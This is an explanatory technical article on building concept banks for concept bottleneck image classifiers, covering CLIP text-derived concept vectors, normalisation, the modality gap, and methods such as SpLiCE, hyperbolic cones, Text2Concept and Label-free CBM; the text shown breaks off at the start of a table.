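# Building Concept Banks for Concept Bottleneck Models: Text-Derived Concept Vectors and How They Limit Accuracy

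## What a concept bank is and where it sits in the model

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that predicts a label only from scores for a list of concepts. A concept is a property that a person can name and recognise, such as "striped" or "has a curved beak". An ordinary image classifier computes a label from pixels through many learned quantities, almost none of which have names. A CBM inserts one layer in which each entry is the score for a named concept.

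Bird identification is the usual example. Given a photograph, the first part of the model computes a number for "curved beak", another for "barred wing" and another for "red head". The second part, the label predictor, weighs these numbers and outputs a species. Suppose it labels a curlew "woodpecker". A birdwatcher can read the three numbers, notice that "curved beak" is far too low, perhaps because grass hides half the beak, then enter a higher value and run the label predictor again. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) describe two promises of this design. Interpretability means that a person can inspect the concepts behind a decision, and intervenability means that a person can correct the decision by correcting the concepts. Without them there would be little reason to build a bottleneck, since narrowing the path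 from image to label can only remove information.

The concept bank stores the list of concepts as k vectors, one per concept, each with its name, so that a computer can compare the concepts with an image. *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the term for the textual concepts themselves, while *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) uses it for the matrix of vectors. A working bank needs both the vectors, to score images, and the names, to show what each score means.

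### The 2020 original and the price of its labels

By 2009, systems for faces and for animals predicted attributes first and then the label, but end-to-end neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with modern networks. Its model computes f(g(x)), where g maps the input x to k concept values and f maps those values to the label. Here g is a whole network with k output neurons, not a bank of vectors, and it learns from triples (x, c, y) of an image x, its concept labels c and its class y.

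Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. An independent model trains f on the true concept labels and g on the images, and combines them only at test time. A sequential model trains g first, then trains f on the concept values that g predicts. A joint model trains both at once, minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. On 200 bird species, the independent and sequential models misclassified about 24% of test images, compared with 19.9% for the joint model and 17.5% for a standard network trained without concept labels. The joint model came closest to the standard network because training could adjust its concept layer to improve label prediction.

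That freedom makes the model harder to correct. In a second task, grading knee arthritis from X-rays with ten clinical concepts, supplying the true values of two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a four-level scale. But in a joint model with a very small λ, supplying true concept values made the predictions slightly worse. In the bird task, Koh and colleagues replaced concepts in groups, so that one answer about wing colour set every wing-colour attribute at once, and it took several such answers to produce a large gain. All of these corrections used stored labels to simulate an expert who never makes mistakes, so the gains are optimistic.

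The bird photographs come from CUB, the dataset used in most of this research. Wah, Branson and colleagues describe its 11,788 images of 200 species in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, answered 28 questions about each image, which produced 312 binary attributes per image, or nearly 3.7 million labels in total. The labels are noisy because workers disagree, for example over whether a belly is red or rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species (if most crow images are labelled as having black wings, all of them are) and kept the attributes present in at least ten species. This left the 112 attributes commonly used today. The voted labels can still be wrong for individual images. Saralajew and colleagues found that they match the per-image labels on only about 82% of image–concept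 pairs, partly because a leg colour typical of the species may be out of sight in a given photograph. Classifiers given only the per-image labels identified the correct species at most 37.5% of the time.

CUB is at least labelled. The other datasets that recur in work on concept banks come with class labels only:

- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes, each hold 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes (airplane, frog, truck) and in 100 finer ones.
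- ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.28 million training images of objects and animals in 1,000 classes.
- Places365 is a scene-recognition dataset of similar size, with classes such as "mountain".
- HAM10000 is a set of 10,015 magnified photographs of pigmented skin lesions, which Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, released for training diagnostic models.

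Most lesions in HAM10000 are ordinary moles, one of its seven types, so plain accuracy can make a classifier look better than it is, as *A comprehensive study of skin lesion segmentation and classification* points out. Concept-bank papers often reduce the task to benign against malignant and report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the classifier scores a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. Caltech, which hosts CUB, warns that some of CUB's photographs are also in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may already have trained on some of CUB's test images.

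Training the 2020 design on the datasets in that list would first require concept labels, which Koh and colleagues named as its drawback. Adding a concept would mean going through every training image again. Yuksekgonul and colleagues avoided most of this labeling by starting from a pretrained network. They left the network unchanged and looked for a direction in its internal space for each concept, using either 50 pairs of example images with and without the concept, usually from a different dataset, or only the concept's name. On CUB, the original design needed about twenty times as many annotations to reach similar accuracy. In *Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) also had the language model GPT-3 write the list of concepts, which made a CBM for ImageNet practical. Removing the annotators also removed the check they provided. People had marked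 curved beaks in thousands of images for the 2020 design, whereas the "curved beak" vector in a bank made from words relies entirely on the pretrained model that produced it.

### Embeddings and the training of CLIP

The pretrained model is called the backbone. It turns an image into an embedding, a vector of d numbers; for ResNet-50, a widely used image network, d is 2,048. A concept vector is a direction in the same space, and the basic way to compare it with an embedding is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results:

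z · c = z₁c₁ + z₂c₂ + … + z_d c_d

Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length one, the dot product equals the cosine similarity.

Comparing an image with a word in this way is meaningful only if both are represented in the same space. CLIP, the model used to build most text-derived banks, provides one. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million internet images and their accompanying texts. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each ends in a linear map into the shared space, and the resulting vector is scaled to length one.

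The training is contrastive. Each step takes a batch of N image–text pairs (N was 32,768) and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. Of these N² combinations, N are real pairs and N² − N are wrong. For image i with embedding zᵢ, and texts with embeddings t₁ to t_N, the loss is

−log [ exp(τ zᵢ · tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(τ zᵢ · tⱼ) ]

where τ is a learned scaling factor. The loss is small when the image's own text scores well above all the others. A mirror-image term does the same for each text against all the images, and training minimises the average of the two. Over many batches, a photograph of a curlew and the sentence that came with it move together while mismatched pairs move apart.

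This objective rewards a real image-text pair only for scoring higher than the other pairings in the batch, so no particular cosine value means that a concept is present. It also matches whole texts to whole images, so nothing in it ties the word "beak" to the part of the image where the beak is.

CLIP can classify images without training on the classes. It embeds a sentence such as "A photo of a curlew" for each class and picks the class whose text embedding is closest to the image embedding. Radford and colleagues observe that this is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, without using any of the labelled training images. Embedding "curved beak" in place of the class name gives one row of a concept bank.

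### From scores to a label

In symbols, the image embedding is z, a vector with d entries. The bank is C, a matrix with k rows and d columns, whose rows are the concept vectors. The concept scores are

s = Cz

which is k dot products at once. The label predictor computes Ws + b, where W has one row per class and one column per concept, and b holds one constant per class. The class with the largest entry is the prediction. For the curlew in the grass, with invented numbers and b set to zero, this might look as follows.

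| Concept | Score | Weight for curlew | Weight for woodpecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| curved beak | 0.1 | 2 | −1 |
| barred wing | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| red head | 0.2 | −1 | 2 |

The curlew scores 0.2 + 0 − 0.2 = 0 and the woodpecker scores −0.1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.8, so the model predicts "woodpecker". If the birdwatcher raises "curved beak" to 0.9, the curlew's score rises to 1.6, the woodpecker's falls to 0, and the prediction changes to "curlew".

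Measuring how much accuracy the bottleneck loses requires a classifier without it. The usual choice is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on the embeddings while the backbone stays fixed. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced probes to measure how easily a linear classifier can separate the classes using the features at any layer, without changing the network. On CLIP's embeddings, a linear probe reaches 85.4% on ImageNet, about nine points more than the class names alone achieve, so the embeddings hold usable information that those names do not capture. The probe is closely comparable to a CBM because the CBM's output, WCz + b, is also linear in z, but the probe can use any weights, while the CBM is limited to linear combinations of the rows of C.

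Inspection also requires that W be readable. ImageNet's 1,000 classes and a bank of several thousand concepts give millions of weights, and nobody can check a decision that sums thousands of small contributions. Most label predictors are therefore sparse, meaning that most of their weights are exactly zero. The standard tool is the elastic net, which adds a penalty to the classification loss:

λ [ α Σ|w| + (1 − α) ½ Σw² ]

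Both sums run over all entries w of W. The absolute-value term pushes each weight towards zero with the same force however small the weight is, so many weights reach zero. The squared term pushes less as a weight shrinks, so it restrains large weights without setting small ones to zero. λ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Oikarinen and colleagues use α = 0.99 and tune λ until each class keeps 25 to 35 concepts.

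*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) found evidence that sparsity helps people predict a model's output. The paper applied the sparsity penalty to the last layer of ordinary networks, and about 20 of ResNet-50's 2,048 features per class were enough for an accurate ImageNet classifier. Participants then saw visualisations of five features that the model used for an unnamed class, with their weights, and chose which of three photographs they thought the model would rate highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one, compared with 33% for guessing. The features in this test had no names, which a concept bank would add.

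Sparsity can sometimes reduce accuracy substantially, though. When Oikarinen and colleagues fitted sparse layers directly to embeddings, without concepts, accuracy fell by less than two points on CUB and ImageNet but from 70.1% to 58.3% on CIFAR-100. This is probably because the backbones used for CUB and ImageNet had been trained on those datasets' classes, while the CIFAR-100 backbone had not. When a CBM is less accurate than a dense linear probe, part of the gap may therefore come from its sparse layer rather than its concept bank.

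It is hard to tell from published accuracies how much the bank itself contributes. On CIFAR-100, Yuksekgonul and colleagues raised accuracy from 52% to 60% with the same backbone by replacing 170 concepts learned from example images with 527 concepts taken from text. Yet in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) got more than 85% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet from a CBM whose "concepts" were random strings of letters. This is a case of leakage, in which scores carry label information that the concept names do not account for. According to *AnyBottle* (2026), models built without annotations also typically have larger vocabularies than any task needs, which makes them harder to inspect. The two questions to answer are how to turn words into a useful bank of vectors, and how far that bank determines the accuracy of the label predictor built on it.

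## Turning a concept into a unit vector

Yuksekgonul and colleagues obtain a concept vector either from example images or from the concept's name. The first method works with any backbone, while the second needs one with a matching text encoder, such as CLIP's.

### Two routes to a direction

The image route yields a concept activation vector, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018 to test whether a trained network represents a given concept. For "striped", one collects images that show stripes and images that do not, 50 pairs in the work of Yuksekgonul and colleagues. The frozen backbone turns the 100 images into 100 embeddings. A linear support vector machine then fits a flat boundary between the two groups, as far as possible from the nearest embeddings on either side. The boundary is the set of points z for which

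v · z + a = 0

The vector v is normal (perpendicular) to the boundary and points to the striped side. It becomes the concept vector. The constant a, which sets where along v the boundary lies, is not used again. The bank therefore stores the direction in which stripes lie, but not how far an image must go in that direction to count as striped.

The example images determine what v represents, including anything they have in common besides the concept. If most of the striped images are zebras and most of the others are cars, v will point partly towards animals. Separating the examples perfectly is also weak evidence that v tracks stripes. ResNet-50's embeddings have 2,048 dimensions, enough for a flat boundary to separate practically any 50 points from any other 50, even if the images were split at random. Testing v therefore requires images that weren't used to fit it.

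The text route is shorter:

c = f_text("stripes")

where f_text is the text encoder. Adding a concept costs one pass through the encoder, and the names can come from a knowledge graph such as ConceptNet or from a language model. What the vector means now depends on how CLIP's training captions used the word. Yuksekgonul and colleagues consider CLIP good at everyday visual concepts such as "red" or "thorns" and less reliable on specialist ones such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign that dermatologists look for in melanoma. For skin lesions they took the image route, with eight concepts whose examples came from a separate dermatology dataset.

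The normal v is a weighted sum of the striped embeddings minus a weighted sum of the others. In the standard formulation, both sets of weights have the same total, so anything that all image embeddings share cancels out. A text embedding involves no subtraction, so it keeps whatever all text embeddings share, regardless of the concept.

### The score and the length of the vector

Neither route fixes the length of the vector. Yuksekgonul and colleagues score an image embedding z against a concept vector c by

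s = (z · c) / ‖c‖²

where ‖c‖ is the length of c. Multiplying c by this score gives the point nearest to z on the line through c. If c has length one, the denominator is one and the score is simply z · c.

A three-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the text encoder returns (3, 0, 4) for "striped". Its length is √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5, and dividing by 5 gives the unit vector (0.6, 0, 0.8). Let image A have the embedding (0.8, 0, 0.6) and image B the embedding (0, 0.8, 0.6), both of length one. Then

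- image A scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- image B scores 0 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

The table compares these scores with those from the original vector of length 5. The last column shows the label predictor weight at which "striped" adds 1.92 to a class's output for image A.

| Way of scoring | Image A | Image B | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product with (3, 0, 4) | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
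| Dot product with the unit vector | 0.96 | 0.48 | 2 |
| Dot product with (3, 0, 4), divided by squared length | 0.192 | 0.096 | 10 |

Image A scores twice as high as image B in every row. Rescaling a vector does not change the subspace that the bank spans (all sums of multiples of its vectors), and a linear label predictor can undo the rescaling by adjusting its weights. Without a penalty on the weights, all three versions would allow the same accuracy.

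The elastic net penalises large weights more than small ones. With plain dot products, a concept with a long vector needs only a small weight, so the fit tends to keep it over an equally useful concept with a short vector. Dividing the dot product by the vector's squared length favours short vectors instead. For concept activation vectors, plain dot products would favour the concepts that the backbone separates least clearly, because the length of a support vector machine's normal is one divided by the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. Scaling every vector to length one removes the advantage in both directions.

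### Overlapping concepts

Each score gives the embedding's projection onto one concept's line. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the whole list of scores as a projection onto the subspace of the concepts, but the scores are the coordinates of that projection only when the concept vectors are at right angles to one another, and the vectors of related concepts rarely are.

Add a second concept to the example, "banded", with the unit vector (0, 0, 1). Its cosine with "striped" is 0.8. Image A scores 0.96 on "striped" and 0.6 on "banded", but adding 0.96 times the first vector to 0.6 times the second gives about (0.58, 0, 1.37), which is far from image A. The scores have counted the shared part of the two concepts twice. The multiples that do rebuild image A are 1.33 for "striped" and −0.47 for "banded". In general they are

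(CCᵀ)⁻¹ Cz

where CCᵀ is the table of cosines between all pairs of concepts.

An unpenalised label predictor could work equally well from either list, since each can be computed from the other, but a person would interpret the two lists very differently. Image A's score of 0.6 on "banded" comes entirely from the overlap with "striped", yet someone inspecting the model would probably take it as a sign of bands. If the bank has more concepts than the embedding has dimensions, the inverse above does not exist, and infinitely many sets of multiples rebuild the same image.

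### Wording the prompt and standardising the scores

The text vector for a concept also depends on the sentence around its name. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) shows an ImageNet photograph of a dog that CLIP classifies correctly when the choices are "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a frog", but misclassifies as a frog when they are "photograph of the dog" and "photograph of the frog". Across a dataset, changing the template can reduce such models' accuracy by more than 6%. These tests used class names, but concept names pass through the same encoder, and there is no obvious reason for them to be less sensitive to the template.

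The usual remedy is to put the concept into several templates, scale each resulting embedding to length one, and average them. The mean is then rescaled to length one, because the mean of unit vectors that differ is shorter than one. Before that last rescaling, a vector's dot product with the mean equals the mean of its dot products with the separate embeddings, so effects peculiar to one wording partly cancel. Radford and colleagues averaged 80 templates for the ImageNet classes and gained 3.5 percentage points in accuracy over a single template. However, averaging doesn't remove what the templates have in common, and templates written for nouns don't suit every concept. "A photo of a" works with "curved beak" but is ungrammatical with "striped".

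A second adjustment concerns the scores. Tapli and colleagues standardise them over the training set:

s′ = (s − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean score and σ the standard deviation. If one computes both separately for each concept, every concept ends up with the same spread, and the length of c drops out altogether, since doubling c doubles s, μ and σ alike. The elastic net then treats all concepts equally whether or not their vectors have length one. The drawback is that a concept absent from every training image still gets slightly varying scores, and standardising inflates this noise to the same spread as the scores of a useful concept. It also makes a score relative to the dataset. A value of 2 for "striped" means two standard deviations above the average training image, so the same zebra would score lower in a collection of zebras than in a collection of vehicles.

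### The modality gap

CLIP's loss only compares matching image-caption pairs with mismatched ones, so an image and its own caption need not lie close together. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions and found that the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding were 0.82 apart, where the maximum possible distance is 2. Images and texts occupied completely separate regions. They named this the modality gap and also found it in models for video, medical images and protein sequences.

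"Mind the Gap" traces the gap between image and text embeddings to the start of training. A network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In an untrained ResNet, the average cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings was 0.99. Two encoders with different random weights start in different cones, and the contrastive loss then keeps them apart.

Later experiments removed the initial separation, and the gap still appeared. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, attribute the gap mainly to the data. A caption mentions a few salient objects and leaves out most of what the image shows, so the image encoder cannot predict which details the caption includes. They tested this by training models on synthetic digits while varying how many attributes each caption listed. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive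 loss in multi-modal representation learning*, removed language from the experiment. They gave two encoders identical starting weights and fed them two randomly distorted copies of the same handwritten digit. The embeddings overlapped at first but separated almost immediately when the temperature (the reciprocal of the scaling factor τ in CLIP's loss) was 0.01, the value CLIP reaches. They attribute the gap to the loss, which falls when wrong pairs move apart and so rewards moving one encoder's outputs away from the other's. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) had already proposed the name "contrastive gap" for the same reason.

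A gap can therefore form without different starting cones. Sparse captions may still contribute to it, since the two copies of a digit also differed in random details that neither encoder could predict from the other copy.

For a concept bank, the shape of the gap matters more than its origin. Chowers and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, when image and text embeddings start as two tight, separate clusters, training first removes the variation along the gap and then leaves the gap unchanged. The gap remains because the loss is already near zero once each image lies closer to its own text than to any other. Every image-text pair is then separated by the same gap vector, which is at right angles to the directions in which the embeddings vary.

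A gap of that kind does no harm to a trained label predictor. Write the image embedding as z = z′ + g, where z′ is the embedding without the offset and g is the same for all images. Then

Cz = Cz′ + Cg

The term Cg contains one number per concept and does not depend on the image. The class outputs become

WCz + b = WCz′ + (b + WCg)

and fitting b absorbs the difference. In the example, an offset of (0, 0, −0.5) lowers the "striped" score by 0.4 for both images, to 0.56 and 0.08. With a weight of 2, the class output falls by 0.8 for each, and a bias 0.8 higher restores it. Standardising the scores would remove the shift as well.

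Classification from class names alone has no fitted bias to absorb the same constants, so they affect its predictions. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, subtracted a fixed offset along the gap from every image embedding. This changed 27% of the predictions and lowered average accuracy from 60.7% to 58.7%. Results about the gap in that setting do not carry over to a CBM with a trained label predictor.

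The argument holds only if nobody rescales the embeddings to length one after removing the offset, because rescaling divides each image's embedding by a different number. Moving the text vectors by h instead changes each score by h · z, which is the same for all images only if h is perpendicular to the directions in which images vary. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language*, checked this for CLIP and found an average cosine of 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.06, between the gap and an image's deviation from the mean.

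In practice, the gap is only roughly constant. Zhang and colleagues computed a separate gap for each class and compared its direction with that of the overall gap. The average cosine was 0.94 on a dataset of everyday photographs and 0.83 on ImageNet. For single image–text pairs from the photograph dataset, it was 0.70. The embedding is therefore better written as z = z′ + g + e, where e differs from image to image. Each concept score then includes a term c · e, which a constant bias cannot remove. If e is similar for all wading birds, it can raise the "curved beak" score for all of them, whatever their beaks look like, and the label predictor can learn to use the raised score.

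Subtracting the mean from each modality does not change this part. Sharma and Saxena found that a single direction accounts for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the two means. But after they centred both modalities, the distributions still differed in 21 of 23 combinations of model and dataset. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) also reports that matching the means does not merge the two distributions.

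For each class, Schrodi and colleagues ranked the other classes by closeness, once among the image embeddings and once among the text embeddings, and counted the pairs of classes that the two rankings put in opposite order. On CIFAR-100, about half the pairs were reversed, as expected from two random rankings. The measure gives distant classes as much weight as near ones, so it probably exaggerates the mismatch, but no single shift could correct a mismatch of this kind.

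### Rebuilding the image from concepts

Dot products score each concept as if the others did not exist. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, instead look for a few text vectors that add up to the image embedding. Their vocabulary holds 15,000 common words and two-word phrases from image captions. For each image they solve

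minimise ‖Cᵀw − z‖² + 2λ Σ wᵢ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0

The first term measures how far the weighted sum of concept vectors is from the image. The second term, the absolute-value term of the elastic net, is applied here to the weights of a single image and sets most of them to zero. Bhalla and colleagues set λ so that 5 to 20 concepts remain.

In the "striped" and "banded" example, the unrestricted solution for image A gave "banded" a weight of −0.47. With negative weights forbidden and λ = 0.2, "banded" gets zero and "striped" gets 0.96 − 0.2 = 0.76. This removes the spurious 0.6 for "banded", which "striped" already accounts for. The drawback is that a concept's weight now depends on the other concepts in the vocabulary, so adding a third could lower the weight of "striped" even if the image stays the same.

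Bhalla and colleagues forbid negative weights because few concepts have a meaningful opposite (a tiger, for example, has none), and because even antonyms do not point in opposite directions in CLIP's space. This restriction makes the modality gap an obstacle, because image and text embeddings lie in separate cones, with cosines near zero between them, and positive multiples of text vectors stay in the text cone. The method therefore first subtracts the mean image embedding from z and the mean concept embedding from each concept, then rescales all the resulting vectors to length one. Leaving out this step made the results worse on all three measures they used.

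The method also assumes that CLIP represents a combination of things roughly as a sum of their embeddings. In a test of this assumption, two images were pasted into opposite corners of a blank one, and the embedding of the result was approximated by a weighted sum of the two original embeddings. The best weights were close to one half each, but the approximation had a cosine similarity of only about 0.76 with the true embedding, so addition is only a fair approximation.

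The sparse sums keep much of CLIP's accuracy when used to classify images from class names, but they are poor reconstructions, often no closer to the original embedding than sums over random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to non-semantic content in the embeddings, but it is equally consistent with visual content that has no one- or two-word name. On ImageNet, where many classes are species such as the red-breasted merganser, adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy significantly, which suggests that missing words were at least part of the problem.

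Editing the weights partly achieves the intended effect. On photographs of celebrities, setting the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero cut the accuracy of detecting glasses from 88% to 69%, while accuracy on gender fell only from 97% to 96%. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) classes SpLiCE as a tool for interpretation rather than a classifier. One can train a label predictor on its weights, as Bhalla and colleagues did for these photographs, but every new image then requires solving an optimisation problem instead of doing one matrix multiplication.

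### Concepts as cones in hyperbolic space

Cosine similarity is symmetric, but many relations between concepts are not, such as the fact that every dog is an animal. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) uses a backbone that embeds images and texts in hyperbolic space, a curved space whose volume grows exponentially with distance from the origin, like the number of branches in a tree. General concepts lie near the origin and specific ones farther out, so an embedding's length indicates how specific the concept is, and scaling it to one would destroy that information. The hierarchy collapsed when Uyterlinde and colleagues mapped ordinary CLIP embeddings, which all have length one, into hyperbolic space.

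Each concept has a cone that opens away from the origin, and an image matches the concept if it falls inside. With the constants that Uyterlinde and colleagues chose, a concept whose embedding has length ℓ has a cone of half-width

ω = arcsin( 0.08 / (√0.1 · ℓ) )

and its score is

s = max( 0, η − φ/ω )

where φ is the angle between the cone's axis and the direction from the concept to the image, and η sets how strict the test is. A general concept with ℓ = 0.27 has a half-width of about 70°, and a specific one with ℓ = 0.5 has about 30°. Suppose an image lies at an angle of 35° to both and η is 1.2. The general concept then scores 0.70 and the specific one 0.05. At a slightly wider angle the specific concept would score exactly zero, so the scores are sparse before any penalty acts on the label predictor.

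Uyterlinde and colleagues compared this with cosine scores from a CLIP model trained on the same 20 million image–text pairs. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, first with 10 effective concepts (the average number of concepts with non-zero weight per class) and then with the best number of concepts. SUN397 is a dataset of scenes.

| Dataset | Cones, 10 concepts | Cosine, 10 concepts | Cones, best | Cosine, best |
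|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 54.4 | 48.9 | 72.2 | 67.9 |
| SUN397 | 58.3 | 53.4 | 72.3 | 70.5 |
| ImageNet | 34.6 | 15.3 | 58.1 | 55.3 |
| CUB | 20.8 | 11.0 | 45.3 | 41.8 |

The advantage on ImageNet is large with few concepts and small with many. Much of the small advantage with many concepts comes from the backbone, since cosine scores on the hyperbolic backbone reach 57.9% at best, only 0.2 points below the cones. The original CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs, reaches 73.8% with cosine scores.

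The cones also let a user correct a whole branch at once. Suppressing "animal", for example, suppresses every concept inside its cone. The scores follow the hierarchy only partly, although Uyterlinde and colleagues call them consistent by construction. On SUN397, the parent concept was active in 17% of the cases in which its child was at the strictest setting, and in 84% at the loosest. For cosine scores on the same backbone, the figures were 5% and 44%.

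A hierarchy suits bird identification poorly because species differ mostly in local attributes, such as a spotted wing or a curved beak, and neither of these is a kind of the other. On CUB, the cones still beat cosine scores from the CLIP model with equal training data, but their best accuracy was below the 55.0% that cosine scores reach on the original CLIP. Uyterlinde and colleagues point to attributes such as "white undertail covert" and "white undertail feather", which may get nearly the same embedding even when the difference between them separates two species.

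## Text concepts for image models that have no text encoder

CLIP's text vectors only work with CLIP's image embeddings. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs and class numbers produces embeddings with 2,048 entries, while the CLIP model ViT-B/16 uses 512, so the dot product of a ResNet embedding and a CLIP text vector is undefined. Equal dimensions would not help, because nothing in the ResNet's training ties its directions to words. Rotating all the ResNet's embeddings and its classification weights in the same way would leave its predictions unchanged, but it would change every dot product with the text vector for "striped".

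Using CLIP as the backbone avoids the problem but can mean giving up a better classifier. On CUB, Uyterlinde and colleagues got at most 55.0% accuracy with cosine scores on CLIP, while the small ResNet-18 that Oikarinen and colleagues used reaches 76.7% after being trained on the bird species themselves.

Three methods keep the image model frozen and train a small addition that connects it to words. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) proposes Text2Concept. The Label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues uses a different connection. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) does not use CLIP.

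| | Text2Concept | Label-free CBM | CLIP-free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | CLIP's | CLIP's | one trained only on text |
| Images for training the addition | any, unlabelled | those of the task, without concept labels | those of the task, unlabelled |
| What the addition learns to reproduce | CLIP's image embeddings | CLIP's score for each concept | the classifier's own class probabilities |
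| Adding a concept | encode its name | train another output | encode its name |

### Mapping the image model into CLIP's space

Text2Concept passes each training image through both the image model and CLIP's image encoder. For image i, call the results zᵢ and uᵢ. The method then fits a matrix M and a constant vector m that predict the second from the first:

minimise (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Mzᵢ + m − uᵢ‖²

This is ordinary linear regression, repeated for each of CLIP's 512 coordinates. Text plays no part in it. Afterwards, Mz + m lies among CLIP's image embeddings, so one can compare it with any text vector c that CLIP's text encoder produces. The dot product is

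c · (Mz + m) = (Mᵀc) · z + c · m

The vector Mᵀc is therefore a concept vector in the image model's space, and c · m is a constant that a label predictor's bias can absorb. Moayeri and colleagues use the cosine, which also divides by the length of Mz + m. They also trained a map in the other direction, from CLIP's image embeddings to the image model's space, and applied it to text vectors. It worked less well, possibly because CLIP's space has fewer dimensions than most of the image models' spaces. The modality gap may also contribute, since the map was trained only on images.

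Moayeri and colleagues tested the map by classifying images from class names alone. Vision transformers trained without labels reached 85% accuracy at sorting ImageNet images into 17 broad categories such as salamander and turtle, but most models barely beat chance at reading digits. Regression outputs the average for anything it cannot predict from z, so if an image model's features do not distinguish a 3 from an 8, the mapped embeddings won't either. Most models did better than CLIP at naming colours, but that test consisted of 11 plain patches, one per colour.

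The CBM experiment used RIVAL10, a ten-class set of ImageNet images with labels for 28 attributes. A label predictor that used 28 text-derived scores from a ResNet-50 reached 93.8% accuracy, close to the 94.5% of a linear classifier given the true attribute labels. The scores themselves were much less accurate, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.8. Values were near-perfect for parts of objects and lowest for colours. Since the ResNet had already been trained on ImageNet's classes, the high class accuracy probably comes more from its embeddings than from correct attribute scores. Inspecting the scores can help explain errors. For example, the model labelled a truck "ship" largely because the sky produced a high score for "blue".

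Regression can also rely on coincidences. If squirrels usually appear in trees, the map can predict the "in a tree" part of CLIP's embedding from the squirrel alone. Moayeri and colleagues ranked the images within each class by their score for "in a tree", and the top images showed trees while the bottom ones did not. This suggests that the map captures more than the class, but the evidence is a visual check of selected examples.

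Every Text2Concept score is a function of z, and the results on digits and colours differ from CLIP's, so Sammani and colleagues' objection that the method in practice interprets CLIP and not the classifier is too strong. But the words do get their meaning entirely from CLIP. The approach remains in use. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the same objective, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) fits maps in both directions, and *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) fits a separate map for each component of an image model, so that the mapped parts add up to CLIP's embedding.

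### Imitating CLIP's concept scores

Label-free CBM skips CLIP's embedding and reproduces only the scores it needs. It starts from a list of k concept names, which GPT-3 writes, and the N training images of the task. CLIP scores every image against every name. For one concept this gives a list p of N numbers. The method then trains a matrix with k rows and d columns, starting from random values, whose rows act as concept vectors for the frozen backbone. The dot products of one row with all N embeddings form a second list, q, and training makes q resemble p. The measure of resemblance is called cos cubed:

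sim(q, p) = (q̄³ · p̄³) / (‖q̄³‖ ‖p̄³‖)

The bar marks a standardised list, and the cube applies to each entry. Training maximises the sum of this similarity over all k concepts and stops when the similarity on held-out images starts to fall.

Standardising matters because CLIP's scores for a concept fall in a narrow positive range, so the score lists for two concepts have a cosine similarity close to 1 even if the concepts are unrelated. Subtracting the mean leaves only the differences between images. Dividing by the standard deviation matters less because cosine similarity doesn't depend on scale.

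Without the cube, the formula would be the ordinary correlation between the two lists, which gives considerable weight to the many images where the concept is absent and small score differences mean little. Cubing turns a standardised score of 3 into 27 and a score of 0.5 into 0.125, so the images with extreme scores dominate. Negative scores stay negative because the power is odd.

Suppose one of six images shows a zebra. The invented scores below already have mean zero, and the last two columns compare each row with CLIP's.

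| | Zebra | Other five images | Correlation | Cos cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
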